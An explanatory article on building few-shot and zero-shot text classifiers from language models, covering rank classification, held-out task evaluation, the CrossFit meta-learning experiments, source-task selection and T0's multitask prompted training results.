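# Few-shot language-model classifiers on unseen tasks: what training on many prompted tasks transfers

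## What it means to classify on a task the model was not trained on

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. The ordinary way to build one is to collect thousands of examples, pay people to label them, and train a model on them. A few-shot classifier has only a handful of labelled examples, and a zero-shot classifier has only a description of the categories. In 2021 several research groups began building both kinds by training a general-purpose language model further on dozens of other labelled problems. They then tested it on a problem that was not among them. Whether the extra training helps depends a good deal on how the experiment is set up.

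### From continuing text to choosing a label

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, engineers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming tokens (words or parts of words). The training text contains examples of some tasks, even though nobody gives the model a list of them. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that the web has many trivia pages with questions followed by answers, which amount to labelled data for question answering. The pretrained network is called the base model, and the text it continues is called the prompt.

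Take an invented message that a spam filter has to judge. The zero-shot version of the problem is a single prompt:

> Message: Your parcel is waiting at our depot. Pay £1.99 at the link to release it. Is this spam?

With k = 2 labelled examples in the prompt, the same problem looks like this:

> Message: Lunch has moved to one o'clock, same place. Is this spam? No.
>
> Message: You have won a phone. Send your card number to claim it. Is this spam? Yes.
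>
> Message: Your parcel is waiting at our depot. Pay £1.99 at the link to release it. Is this spam?

This is in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. Fine-tuning instead trains the model on the two labelled messages repeatedly, often for a few hundred steps, adjusting the weights to make the right answers more likely. The filter then gets the parcel message in the zero-shot form. Fine-tuning produces a separate set of weights for every new task, whereas in-context learning requires the model to process the examples again with every message.

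In all three forms the model's output is a probability for every possible continuation, most of which are not labels at all. Rank classification turns this into a decision. One lists the allowed answers, computes how probable each is as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest. For a label ℓ made of tokens w₁ to w_T the score is

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

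If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the filter reports spam, even though 96 per cent of the probability went elsewhere. Sanh and colleagues use exactly this rule. (Some later work turns it round and scores the message given the label, the so-called channel method.)

Scoring a label by the product of its token probabilities puts longer labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Suppose the labels are "spam" and "not spam", and the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.20, "not" 0.20, and "spam" after "not" 0.90. The labels then score 0.20 and 0.18, so "spam" wins. The common remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the label's tokens. That gives "not spam" about 0.42 per token against 0.20 for "spam", so "not spam" wins, mainly because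 "spam" is so easy to predict after "not". *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) adds that the products, once rescaled to add up to one, are the model's probability distribution over the label strings, while the averaged scores have no such meaning.

Synonyms cause a further problem because they take probability away from the listed options. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) ask a model what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but the model's probability goes largely to "bathtub", which is not on it, and "puddle" can come out ahead. To correct for this, they divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral stub of the prompt. On SST-2, a dataset of favourable and unfavourable film-review sentences, this raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model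 they tested (2.7 billion parameters) from 53.7 to 72.3 per cent without changing its weights. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms cannot change the verdict if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "Yes" has 0.70 and "No" has 0.10, at most 0.20 lies outside the list, which is less than the gap of 0.60.

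The choice of scoring method seems to matter less with current models. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets and found that the scoring method rarely changed accuracy significantly, although replacing the labels with single-token codes lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. In the 2021 and 2022 results, however, a ten-point gain means little if the two models were scored by different rules.

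### Four reasons why other tasks might help

Multi-task prompted training takes many labelled datasets, writes each record as text using a prompt template, and trains the base model to produce the right answer. A model trained this way on, say, film reviews and news topics might become a better spam filter for at least four reasons, and where we should expect to see the gain depends on which of them apply.

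The least interesting thing that training could transfer is answer format. A base model may follow "Is this spam?" with another question or a chatty paragraph. After training on thousands of yes/no questions, it puts its probability on "Yes" and "No". Formats can differ even for the same question. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows one cause-and-effect question from four collections, where the correct output is "1" in one layout and "The bomb exploded." in the others. If only format transfers, performance should improve on any new task with familiar-looking answers, whatever its content. The gain should be largest with no examples in the prompt, and should shrink once examples make the format clear.

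If training teaches skills that tasks share, the gain should be larger for related tasks than for distant ones. For example, training on toxic comments or fake reviews might teach cues that also help detect spam. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, found this pattern in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Its margin over guessing was highest on tasks it had trained on, lower on datasets of a related kind, and lowest on tasks outside every training group. When they controlled which tasks went into training, the trend was similar but not statistically significant, with only two target datasets. Training on a similar task can also hurt. Sanh and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on question paraphrases before an entailment dataset (does one sentence follow from another?) gave worse results than training on entailment alone.

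A third possibility is that the model learns to follow instructions, that is, to connect a task's description with the behaviour it calls for. If so, performance should improve on any task that the prompt describes, and the improvement should disappear if the description is missing or misleading. This was the leading explanation in 2021, but Sanh and colleagues declined to endorse it because other researchers had questioned whether the meaning of the prompts mattered.

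Finally, the model might get better at working out a task from examples. To train this, each prompt must contain k solved examples, and training maximises the probability of the answer to the next one. The gain should appear mainly when the new task also comes with examples in the prompt, and zero-shot scores should hardly move. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden task. The two labelled messages above fit "spam", but they also fit "asks for something" and "comes from a stranger", and further examples would rule some of these out. An instruction i favours a rival task t over the intended task t* by log(p(i | t) / p(i | t*)), the log of how many times likelier that wording would be if the rival were meant.

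All four could operate at once, and most experiments cannot fully separate them. But a gain that appears only zero-shot, or only on tasks closely related to the training tasks, narrows the possible explanations.

### Building a held-out test

To test a model on unseen tasks, researchers group datasets by task, train on some of the tasks, and measure the model on the others. Sanh and colleagues, for instance, held out all their datasets for four tasks, including natural language inference (another name for entailment). A weaker test holds out only particular datasets. If the training data includes email spam detection and the test uses text-message spam, the test set is a held-out dataset. Spam detection is a held-out task only if the training data includes no spam detection of any kind.

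Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) built the *FLEX* benchmark to measure both, and its results show the size of the difference. Their model, UniFew, started from a T5 model that had been further trained on question answering, and it turned every problem into a multiple-choice question. They tested it with and without training on FLEX's training datasets, and fine-tuned it on labelled examples where there were any.

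| Mean accuracy before → after training on other tasks | No labelled examples | One to five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out dataset, related data in training | 67.9 → 87.6 (+19.7) | 72.4 → 86.8 (+14.4) |
| Held-out task | 36.6 → 41.1 (+4.5) | 54.3 → 62.4 (+8.1) |

In the zero-shot setting, the gain on held-out datasets was more than four times the gain on held-out tasks. This difference seems to reflect shared skill, since UniFew had already learned the multiple-choice format before the experiment and format could add little more. However, the held-out-task result comes from only three datasets, so it is tentative.

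Iyer and colleagues made finer distinctions, scoring models separately on new kinds of task, new datasets of a familiar kind, and new examples from datasets used in training. Like much of this literature, they also use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably, so "unseen tasks" in an abstract may mean new kinds of task or only new datasets of a familiar kind.

Even a careful split can fail, partly because researchers have no agreed list of tasks. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets mostly by format and admit that the lines are blurry. For example, a question-answering dataset may consist entirely of questions about what a pronoun or name refers to, which is the held-out task of coreference. They removed sentence completion from training partly because it might be too close to entailment. A researcher who counts phishing detection and spam detection as different tasks can train on one and call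 the other unseen, which makes the result more impressive.

A benchmark may also deliberately keep datasets related to its test tasks in training. *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (2022), which used FLEX to test models trained on a very different collection, notes that FLEX's training and test tasks overlap in subject and type. This overlap favours a model trained on FLEX's collection.

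A task held out of prompted training may still appear in the pretraining text, which nobody splits by task. Sanh and colleagues searched their base model's pretraining text for long strings from the test sets. They found matches for 912 of 10,000 examples in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, for 5.2 per cent of the hypotheses (the sentences to be judged) in the entailment dataset RTE, and for 6 in 1,000 in ANLI, a harder entailment set. Iyer and colleagues instead checked their training tasks for any shared run of thirteen tokens and inspected some 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand. Such audits need access to the data. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) compared 38 models on 22 public classification datasets but could only avoid models whose documentation listed those datasets as training material, and concedes that undocumented overlap may remain. The main reason to be cautious about held-out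 scores from recent models is that the classic test sets have been on the web for years and may have been in the pretraining text.

The last issue is the choice of prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) observed that many few-shot results used prompts picked with a large labelled set, which a real few-shot user would not have. They gave nine language models five examples each and chose the prompt using only those five, for instance by holding out each example in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. On a benchmark of factual questions, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best. Three classification tasks showed the same pattern. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing prompts without test data or, as Sanh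 and colleagues did, by reporting the median over all prompts.

The FLEX principles turn many of these concerns into rules for few-shot benchmarks. A benchmark consists of episodes, each a small classification problem with its own few labelled examples and test set. Bragg and colleagues require a benchmark to score models both with and without training on other tasks, include zero-shot episodes, and supply the labels as words. The number of classes and examples should vary, and some classes should have more examples than others, as happens in practice. The test tasks come with no validation set or unlabelled data.

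Bragg and colleagues say researchers should publish confidence intervals, standard deviations and individual episode results, and run every method on the same episodes. In simulations, a nominal 95 per cent confidence interval was reliably accurate to within a point only with more than 60 episodes. Earlier studies had often used one, five or ten. Bragg and colleagues chose 90 episodes with about 470 test examples each, which fitted a limit of 48 hours on one graphics processor.

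### What to compare the score with

Measuring transfer to a held-out task requires comparing the trained model's score with the base model's. Both models must start from the same pretrained weights and use the same prompts and scoring rule, so that they differ only in the multi-task training. Comparing an 11-billion-parameter model after such training with a larger model from another laboratory can help a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and size.

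The base model should also get k examples in its prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that their instruction-tuned models solved only tasks that the base models could already solve with examples in the prompt. They tested LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and could not rule out test data in pretraining, so the finding may not extend to today's systems. Still, it shows how zero-shot performance can improve greatly without any new ability. If the method fine-tunes on the new task's examples, the base model should be fine-tuned on the same examples for comparison.

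Holtzman and colleagues tested a simple baseline that scores answers without showing the model the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, this amounts to giving the same answer every time, yet it scored 62.2 per cent with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, against 58.5 per cent for ordinary rank classification. Perez and colleagues add that a method tuned on a validation set should be compared with a conventional classifier trained on all the labelled data, including the validation set. For someone who only wants a working zero-shot filter, the relevant baseline may be a specialised model. In Aarab's comparison, the best reranker, a model built to judge whether a document is relevant to a query, reached a macro F1 of 0.72 (an average over classes that balances missed cases against false alarms). General instruction-tuned models of 4 to 12 billion parameters reached at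 most 0.67.

### Small in what respect

In this literature, "small" can describe a model's parameter count or, separately, the number of tasks it was trained on. Sanh and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model counted as small in 2021 because GPT-3 had 175 billion, and researchers soon disagreed about whether multi-task training helps at all below some size. The number of training tasks ranges from FLEX's 11 to the 1,545 that Iyer and colleagues used, by their own generous count.

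"Few-shot" can also refer to labelled examples of the new task, which studies count in different ways. FLEX allows one to five per class, CrossFit used 16 or 32 per class, and other studies give a total. On a banking dataset with 77 customer intents, 16 per class comes to 1,232 labelled messages.

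## CrossFit: training on other tasks before fine-tuning on a new one

Someone with a few dozen labelled messages can build a spam filter by fine-tuning a pretrained model on them. They can also train the model on other labelled problems, such as film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension, before fine-tuning it on the messages. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) compared the two approaches in *CrossFit*, using a collection of 160 datasets. Both approaches start from the same base model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training.

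### Two stages and eight splits

In the first stage, which Ye and colleagues call upstream learning, the model trains on the training tasks. In the second, it fine-tunes on a small labelled sample from a new dataset and then answers that dataset's test questions. The second stage starts again from the upstream weights for each test dataset.

The 160 datasets form the NLP Few-shot Gym, which Ye and colleagues assembled from the public Hugging Face library. They kept only English datasets and left out those that need a search engine, a tag for every word, or very long documents. Classification datasets supply 16 training examples per class, and most others, such as question answering, supply 32 in total. A development set of the same size is used to choose the learning rate and batch size. A two-class spam filter would therefore use 64 labelled messages, 32 for training and 32 for development.

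Ye and colleagues also count each dataset as a task. ETHOS, a collection of hate speech, accounts for seven of the 160 tasks, one for each of its labels (race, religion, disability and so on).

CrossFit uses BART-Base, a 139-million-parameter model pretrained to restore corrupted text, for most experiments. It divides its collection of datasets in eight ways. One split is random, with 120 datasets for training, 20 for tuning and 20 for testing. Three splits test on the same ten classification datasets but differ in whether all, about half or none of their 45 training datasets are classification. Each of the other four holds out a whole kind of problem: natural language inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension or multiple-choice questions.

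### Multi-task training and meta-learning

The simplest upstream method is multi-task training on the pooled examples, which takes about 17,000 updates in the *CrossFit* repository's script. The resulting weights do well on the training tasks without further tuning, but the second stage needs weights that do well after fine-tuning on a small sample.

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, trains for that directly. Each round has four steps:

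1. Pick a training task, and draw one batch S from its training examples and another batch Q from its development examples.
2. Take a temporary fine-tuning step on S, which moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; S), where L is the loss and α the step size.
3. Measure the loss of the temporary weights θ′ on Q.
4. Go back to θ and change it in the direction that would have made the loss in step 3 smaller.

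A made-up model with a single weight w shows why MAML might work better than multi-task training. Task A has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0, and task B has the loss 0.25(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. Multi-task training minimises the sum of the two and settles at w = 2, near A's optimum, because A's loss is steeper. But fine-tuning also reduces steep losses fastest. From w = 2, one gradient step with learning rate α = 0.4 moves w to 0.4 on task A but only to 3.6 on task B, for a total loss of 10.4. MAML minimises the total loss after that step, so it settles at w = 8. One step from there moves w to 1.6 on A and 8.4 on B, for a total loss of 3.2.

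The difficulty is the cost of step 4. Because θ′ depends on θ, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta'; Q) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla_{\theta'} L(\theta'; Q),$$

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss on S. For BART-Base, H would have about 19 quadrillion entries. Software can avoid writing it out, but the calculation still takes a great deal of memory. First-order MAML drops the αH term and applies the gradient at θ′ straight to θ. Reptile is simpler still: it takes several temporary steps and then moves θ part of the way towards where they ended, θ ← θ + β(θ′ − θ).

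### Average Relative Gain

The test datasets use seven different metrics, including accuracy, F1 and measures of overlap with a reference text, so averaging the raw scores would mean little. Ye and colleagues instead compute the relative change on each test dataset and average the changes. If b is the score after direct fine-tuning and a is the score with upstream training first, the Average Relative Gain (ARG) over n test datasets is

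$$\text{ARG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i - b_i}{b_i}.$$

In the CrossFit paper's example, upstream training raises the F1 score on one dataset from 50 to 70 per cent, a relative gain of 40 per cent, and lowers accuracy on another from 40 to 30 per cent, a relative loss of 25 per cent. The average relative gain (ARG) is (40 − 25) / 2 = 7.5 per cent.

A very low baseline can inflate the average relative gain (ARG). If scores rise from 2 to 6 per cent on one dataset and fall from 80 to 72 on another, the relative changes are +200 and −10 per cent, so the ARG is 95 per cent, although the average score has dropped from 41 to 39. Matthews correlation, one of the seven metrics, is near zero for a classifier that guesses, so tiny changes in it can produce very large relative changes. Gains also count slightly more than equal losses, since going from 40 to 50 is +25 per cent and going from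 50 to 40 is only −20.

### What the splits showed

| Training data → test data | Multi-task | MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (120 → 20 datasets) | 35.06 | 28.50 | 22.69 | 25.90 |
| 45 classification → 10 classification | 11.68 | 9.37 | 10.28 | 13.36 |
| 23 classification, 22 other → same 10 | 11.82 | 9.69 | 13.75 | 14.34 |
| 45 non-classification → same 10 | 11.91 | 9.33 | 11.20 | 14.14 |
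| Other classification → 8 inference | 16.94 | 12.30 | 12.33 | 14.46 |
| Other classification → 4 paraphrase | 18.21 | 17.90 | 21.57 | 19.72 |
| Other question answering → 9 reading comprehension | 32.81 | 27.28 | 28.85 | 28.85 |
| Other question answering → 22 multiple choice | 12.20 | 4.69 | 6.73 | 7.67 |

*ARG in per cent over direct fine-tuning, BART-Base, 2021.*

Every average gain is positive, but individual results vary. Across all four methods and eight splits, Ye and colleagues found that the extra training improved 51.47 per cent of test results by more than 5 per cent in relative terms, changed 35.93 per cent by 5 per cent or less, and worsened 12.60 per cent by more than 5 per cent.

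The random split gives the largest gain, but it also allows training data that is closely related to the test data. *Learning to Initialize* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the datasets in a random split of the same collection. That split trains on middle-school exam questions from the RACE dataset and tests on RACE's high-school questions, and it puts five of the ETHOS labels on one side and two on the other. The 16.94 per cent gain for inference is a better guide to performance on a held-out task, although the two gains are not strictly comparable because they come from different test datasets with different baselines.

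The results on the three splits with the same test data are more surprising. Multi-task training gained 11.68, 11.82 and 11.91 per cent whether the model had trained on classification, a mixture, or no classification. If the gains came mostly from shared skills, training on classification should have helped more on the classification test tasks. One possible explanation is that BART-Base had learned only to repair text, not to answer questions, so any kind of question-and-answer training would teach it the same useful general habit. Ye and colleagues did not test this, but they concede that sorting datasets by format and goal was a flawed way of measuring similarity. For example, Qin and colleagues' list for the non-classification group includes predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews, while one of the ten test datasets involves judging whether a Yelp review is favourable.

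The pattern also depends on how the model adapts to the new task. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompt tuning, which freezes the pretrained model (T5-Large in most of their runs) and trains only 100 extra vectors added before the input. The type of training task then mattered a good deal. MAML improved on prompt tuning alone by 20.16 per cent after training on classification tasks, 10.57 per cent after a mixture of classification and other tasks, and 6.34 per cent after other tasks alone.

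In the 2021 CrossFit experiments, meta-learning was not worth the extra computation. MAML did worse than plain multi-task training in all eight splits, and Reptile did better only in the three that share their test data. Ye and colleagues suggest that one temporary step, the most their memory allowed, may be too few when the model takes 1,000 steps in the second stage. They add that these methods are sensitive to their settings. Qin and colleagues measured this sensitivity on five tuning tasks, where MAML's gain ranged from +10.14 to −16.21 per cent depending on the learning rates and the number of steps. That range is more than twice the widest gap between methods in the CrossFit table. In Qin and colleagues' own tests, MAML did much better than multi-task training on classification (20.16 against −5.64 per cent) and much worse on question answering after training on other question answering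 tasks (−16.59 against 25.65). Neither study gives much reason to prefer one method in general.

Removing related data from training usually shrank the gains. On RACE's high-school questions, the multi-task gain fell from 26.71 per cent in the random split to 7.27 per cent when all other multiple-choice datasets were absent from training. On QuoRef, a reading-comprehension dataset, it fell from 25.47 to 12.25 per cent. But on AI2_ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 1.30 to 6.49 per cent. These comparisons also change the number of training datasets, which is 120 in the random split but only 29 in the multiple-choice split. It is therefore unclear whether the gain on RACE shrank because related datasets were missing or because the training data was less varied.

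More data per training task helped little. Ye and colleagues multiplied the upstream examples in the paraphrase split by two, four and eight, and even eight times the data improved the ARG by only 4 per cent. In Qin and colleagues' classification experiments, training on more datasets did help, with MAML's gain rising from 8.44 per cent with 12 datasets to 20.16 per cent with 45.

The benefit also shrank as the new task's data grew. Ye and colleagues tested three datasets with increasing numbers of examples, starting at 32, and upstream training still helped at about 1,000. On MNLI, an inference dataset with several hundred thousand examples, the advantage faded once the model had all of them.

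According to an April 2022 notice in the repository, a formatting fault in the data processing might affect several datasets. All these scores were published in 2021, before the notice. The fault probably does not overturn gains of 10 or 30 per cent, but differences of a point or two between methods deserve little weight. MetaICL, a later experiment on learning from examples in the prompt, reused the dataset collection.

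### Why some tasks got worse

The tasks in the random split that did worse after upstream training than with direct fine-tuning included CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable, and Domain Crawl, which asks the model to split web domain names into words. Both resemble BART-Base's pretraining, in which the model learned to repair damaged sentences. Repairing sentences teaches a model a lot about which ones are well formed, and inserting the missing spaces in a domain name is itself a kind of repair. Ye and colleagues conjecture that upstream training overwrites some of this knowledge, a phenomenon known as catastrophic forgetting. Direct fine-tuning would avoid this loss because it starts from the pretrained weights.

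They took the idea from Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, who trained RoBERTa-Large on one of eleven datasets and then on one of ten others. Training first on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about everyday events, raised the average target score by 2.6 points, but training first on a grammatical tagging task lowered it by 9.9. Training first on question paraphrases lowered the score on a small inference dataset by 31 points, from 99.1. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also gave the models small diagnostic tests. Models that were better at spotting altered sentences, such as ones with two words swapped, tended to score higher on the target tasks. This fits the idea that pretraining knowledge matters and can be lost, but they too offered forgetting only as a conjecture.

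A direct test would measure how well the model restores corrupted text before and after the upstream stage, and check whether the datasets where scores fall are the ones that rely on that ability. Neither group ran this test. The closest evidence comes from *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment and translation. Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered the score on the other, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning reduced the drop, so overwriting them seems to cause some of it. But these models were not fine-tuned on the second task afterwards, whereas CrossFit's models were, which gave them a chance to recover.

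### Choosing the training tasks

If one result in eight is harmful, it would help to know in advance which training tasks to leave out. The obvious method is to try them one at a time. In *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021), training RoBERTa on one dataset before a second improved results for 53 per cent of the combinations and worsened them for 44 per cent. The average gain was only 2.3 per cent, while the worst losses reached 60 per cent, so a bad choice can hurt more than a good one usually helps.

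Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *TaskWeb*, with about 25,000 runs over 22 datasets and models of 60 to 770 million parameters. They trained a model on a source dataset, then on 1,000 examples of a target, and compared it with a model trained only on the 1,000 examples. Some results were predictable, such as one set of commonsense questions helping another, but others were not, such as questions about social situations helping with inference. The effect had the same sign in both directions in only 97 of 210 pairs, about what chance would give. However, when A helped B and B helped C, A also helped C in 88 per cent of cases with a loose threshold for "helped" and 97 per cent with a strict one.

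This makes it possible to guess which sources will help a new task t without running the experiment. Kim and colleagues' method, TaskShop, scores each source s by going through every other dataset p as an intermediate:

$$TS(s,t) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{T(s \to p) + F(p \to t)}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,F(s \to t).$$

Here T(s → p) is the transfer already measured from s to p, and F is a rough estimate of how related two tasks are, which needs at most 32 examples of the new task. The weight λ balances the indirect estimate against the direct one. For a new spam detection task, a source would score well if it had helped with datasets that resemble spam detection, even if the source itself did not.

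Kim and colleagues then trained a T5 model of 3 billion parameters on the five best sources for each of eleven targets and tested it zero-shot. Its accuracy averaged 60.69 per cent, against 58.16 for training on all 21 other datasets with over four times as many examples. Ten sources gave 59.36 and a single one 54.28. The five worst sources gave about 47 per cent, below the 50.51 of five random ones. The advantage of selecting sources over using all of them is less solid than it looks, because more than half of it comes from one dataset, the pronoun puzzles of WSC, where accuracy rose from 44.44 to 59.40. On the other ten targets the gain averages 1.3 points. Bad choices have a much larger effect than good ones. Because they removed only the target dataset from the pool, other inference datasets were still available when the target was inference. The experiment is therefore a test on held-out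 datasets.

Training one source at a time cannot show how sources interact in a mixture. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured mixtures directly, using Qwen3 and Mistral models whose smallest member is four times the size of BART-Base. They generated eight types of question from a set of neuroscience papers and trained on different combinations, always with 6,000 examples in total and never with the target type. A linear model then estimates the target's accuracy:

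$$y = \mu + \sum_S \beta_S z_S,$$

where z is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 if not, and β is the source's effect. The rule for choosing a mixture is to keep the sources with a positive β and drop the rest. Siboni and Rostami wrote down the predictions before training the chosen mixtures. The predictions were off by 2.31 points on average, while assuming that the mixture made no difference was off by 6.20.

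Most of the gain came from removing a single harmful source, a set of critiques of research methods. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, training on all seven other types raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 20 to only 22 per cent. Without the critiques and two other types, accuracy reached 34 per cent. Choosing the sources whose text most resembled the target did 3 to 16 points worse on the hardest questions, partly because the critiques were similar enough to be included. Siboni and Rostami point out that the number of sources in a mixture is the sum of the z's. If scores rise as tasks are added, that shows only that the average added task helps, and any particular one may still do harm. The questions were mostly open-ended, and a program marked the answers against machine-written references, so the size of the effects may not carry over to classification.

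It is still unclear whether such a measurement can be reused on another model. In Siboni and Rostami's experiments, the effects were similar from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and across the two model families, and a mixture chosen on the largest Qwen3 model beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller ones. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns across sizes of T5, but less similar ones in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, brought large gains on other tasks for one Gemma 3 model but small or occasionally negative ones for Qwen 2.5. A change of subject matter may be a bigger obstacle. When Siboni and Rostami moved from neuroscience to cancer research, the estimated effects in the two fields matched poorly, though the cancer collection was also much smaller. They recommend repeating the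 measurement for each new body of text. For the largest model, it took 24 training runs and about 22 hours of GPU time.

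## T0: training on many human-written prompts

CrossFit's models still needed a few dozen labelled examples of each new task. Sanh and colleagues tried to remove that need by training a model called T0 on 39 datasets, rewritten as questions and instructions in ordinary English. They then tested it on four kinds of task that it had not trained on, giving it only a prompt. T0 beat its base model on every test dataset, by a lot on some and a little on others. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain came from the model using its instructions.

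### Writing datasets as prompts

Each T0 template has two parts. The input template produces the text that the model receives, and the target template produces the answer it should give. One input template for inference is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?". Its target template is {Choices[label]}, where Choices is the list "yes, maybe, no" and the label is 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. Take an invented record with the premise "the museum closed for good in 2019", the hypothesis "the museum is open today" and the label 2. The template turns it into this prompt:

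> If the museum closed for good in 2019 is true, is it also true that the museum is open today?

The English is a little clumsy but understandable. Counting from zero, item 2 on the list is "no", so training raises the probability of "no". At test time, rank classification is limited to the answers on the same list.

An open call brought in 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries, who wrote the templates in Jinja, a language normally used to generate web pages. Sanh and colleagues decided against plain Python code because arbitrary programs are hard to analyse afterwards. A fixed set of rules could not have covered so many data formats. The prompts had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Sanh and colleagues removed prompts that required counting or numbered positions, but otherwise encouraged variety. For example, one prompt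 for spotting paraphrases has a website administrator ask whether to merge two posts.

The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts, held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, or 11.7 per dataset on average. Some prompts reverse the original task, for instance by asking for an article that fits a given summary. Sanh and colleagues used these reversed prompts in training but not in testing.

### The base model and the training mixture

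T0 started from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. T5 had learned by filling gaps in a trillion tokens of web text, which is quite different from answering a question, so Sanh and colleagues used T5+LM, a version trained to continue ordinary text on a further 100 billion tokens. T5+LM is the base model in the comparisons below.

Training drew examples from all the datasets in proportion to their size. The sizes differ by two orders of magnitude, so without a cap a few huge datasets would have made up most of the training. Sanh and colleagues therefore treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had only 500,000 divided by its number of templates. They chose the final weights using validation data from the training datasets only, not from the held-out tasks.

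Of the 39 training datasets, 21 are question answering, five are summarisation and two involve writing text from structured data. Only 11 are text classification in the usual sense: five on sentiment, three on topic and three on paraphrase. Sanh and colleagues left out datasets in languages other than English, programming code, structured annotations such as parse trees, and anything that needs specialist knowledge, such as biomedical text. They also dropped potentially harmful material from forums and social media, including a hate-speech dataset. As a result, T0 never trained on spam, toxicity or hate-speech detection, which are among the most common uses of text classifiers.

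None of the datasets involves classifying table rows either. The nearest is WikiBio, where the task is to write a short biography from a bulleted list of a person's details, such as name and nationality, so T0 was trained on rows of data written as text.

### Results on the four held-out tasks

The test covered 11 datasets from four tasks: inference, coreference (working out what a pronoun or gap refers to), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation.

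| Held-out task | Dataset | Answer options | Base model | T0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | RTE | 2 | 51.81 | 81.23 | +29.42 |
| Inference | CB | 3 | 33.93 | 78.57 | +44.64 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 3 | 32.85 | 44.70 | +11.85 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 2 | 3 | 32.90 | 39.40 | +6.50 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 3 | 33.75 | 42.42 | +8.67 |
| Coreference | WSC | 2 | 57.69 | 64.42 | +6.73 |
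| Coreference | Winogrande | 2 | 50.71 | 60.46 | +9.75 |
| Sentence completion | COPA | 2 | 55.00 | 90.79 | +35.79 |
| Sentence completion | StoryCloze | 2 | 48.85 | 94.71 | +45.86 |
| Sentence completion | HellaSwag | 4 | 27.73 | 33.65 | +5.92 |
| Word sense | WiC | 2 | 50.24 | 57.21 | +6.97 |

*Median zero-shot accuracy over all prompts, in per cent, 11-billion-parameter models, 2021.*

The base model was close to guessing on almost every dataset. T0 gained 29 to 46 points on RTE, CB (another inference set), COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect) and StoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a short story). On the other seven datasets, it gained only 6 to 12 points and remained far from reliable.

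Rank classification compares only the allowed answers, so the base model could not lose points by replying in the wrong format. The 29-point gain on RTE therefore cannot come simply from learning to answer "yes" or "no", although the base model may have favoured one answer regardless of the input. The base model also had no solved examples in its prompt, so part of the gain may reflect an ability it already had but did not show without them.

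T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets, all but Winogrande and HellaSwag. GPT-3's published scores come from a single, probably good, prompt per dataset. When Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0, it scored 58.8 per cent with the published prompt, below the reported 63.5, and a median of 52.96 with the other nine. Comparing medians for both models would have favoured T0 even more.

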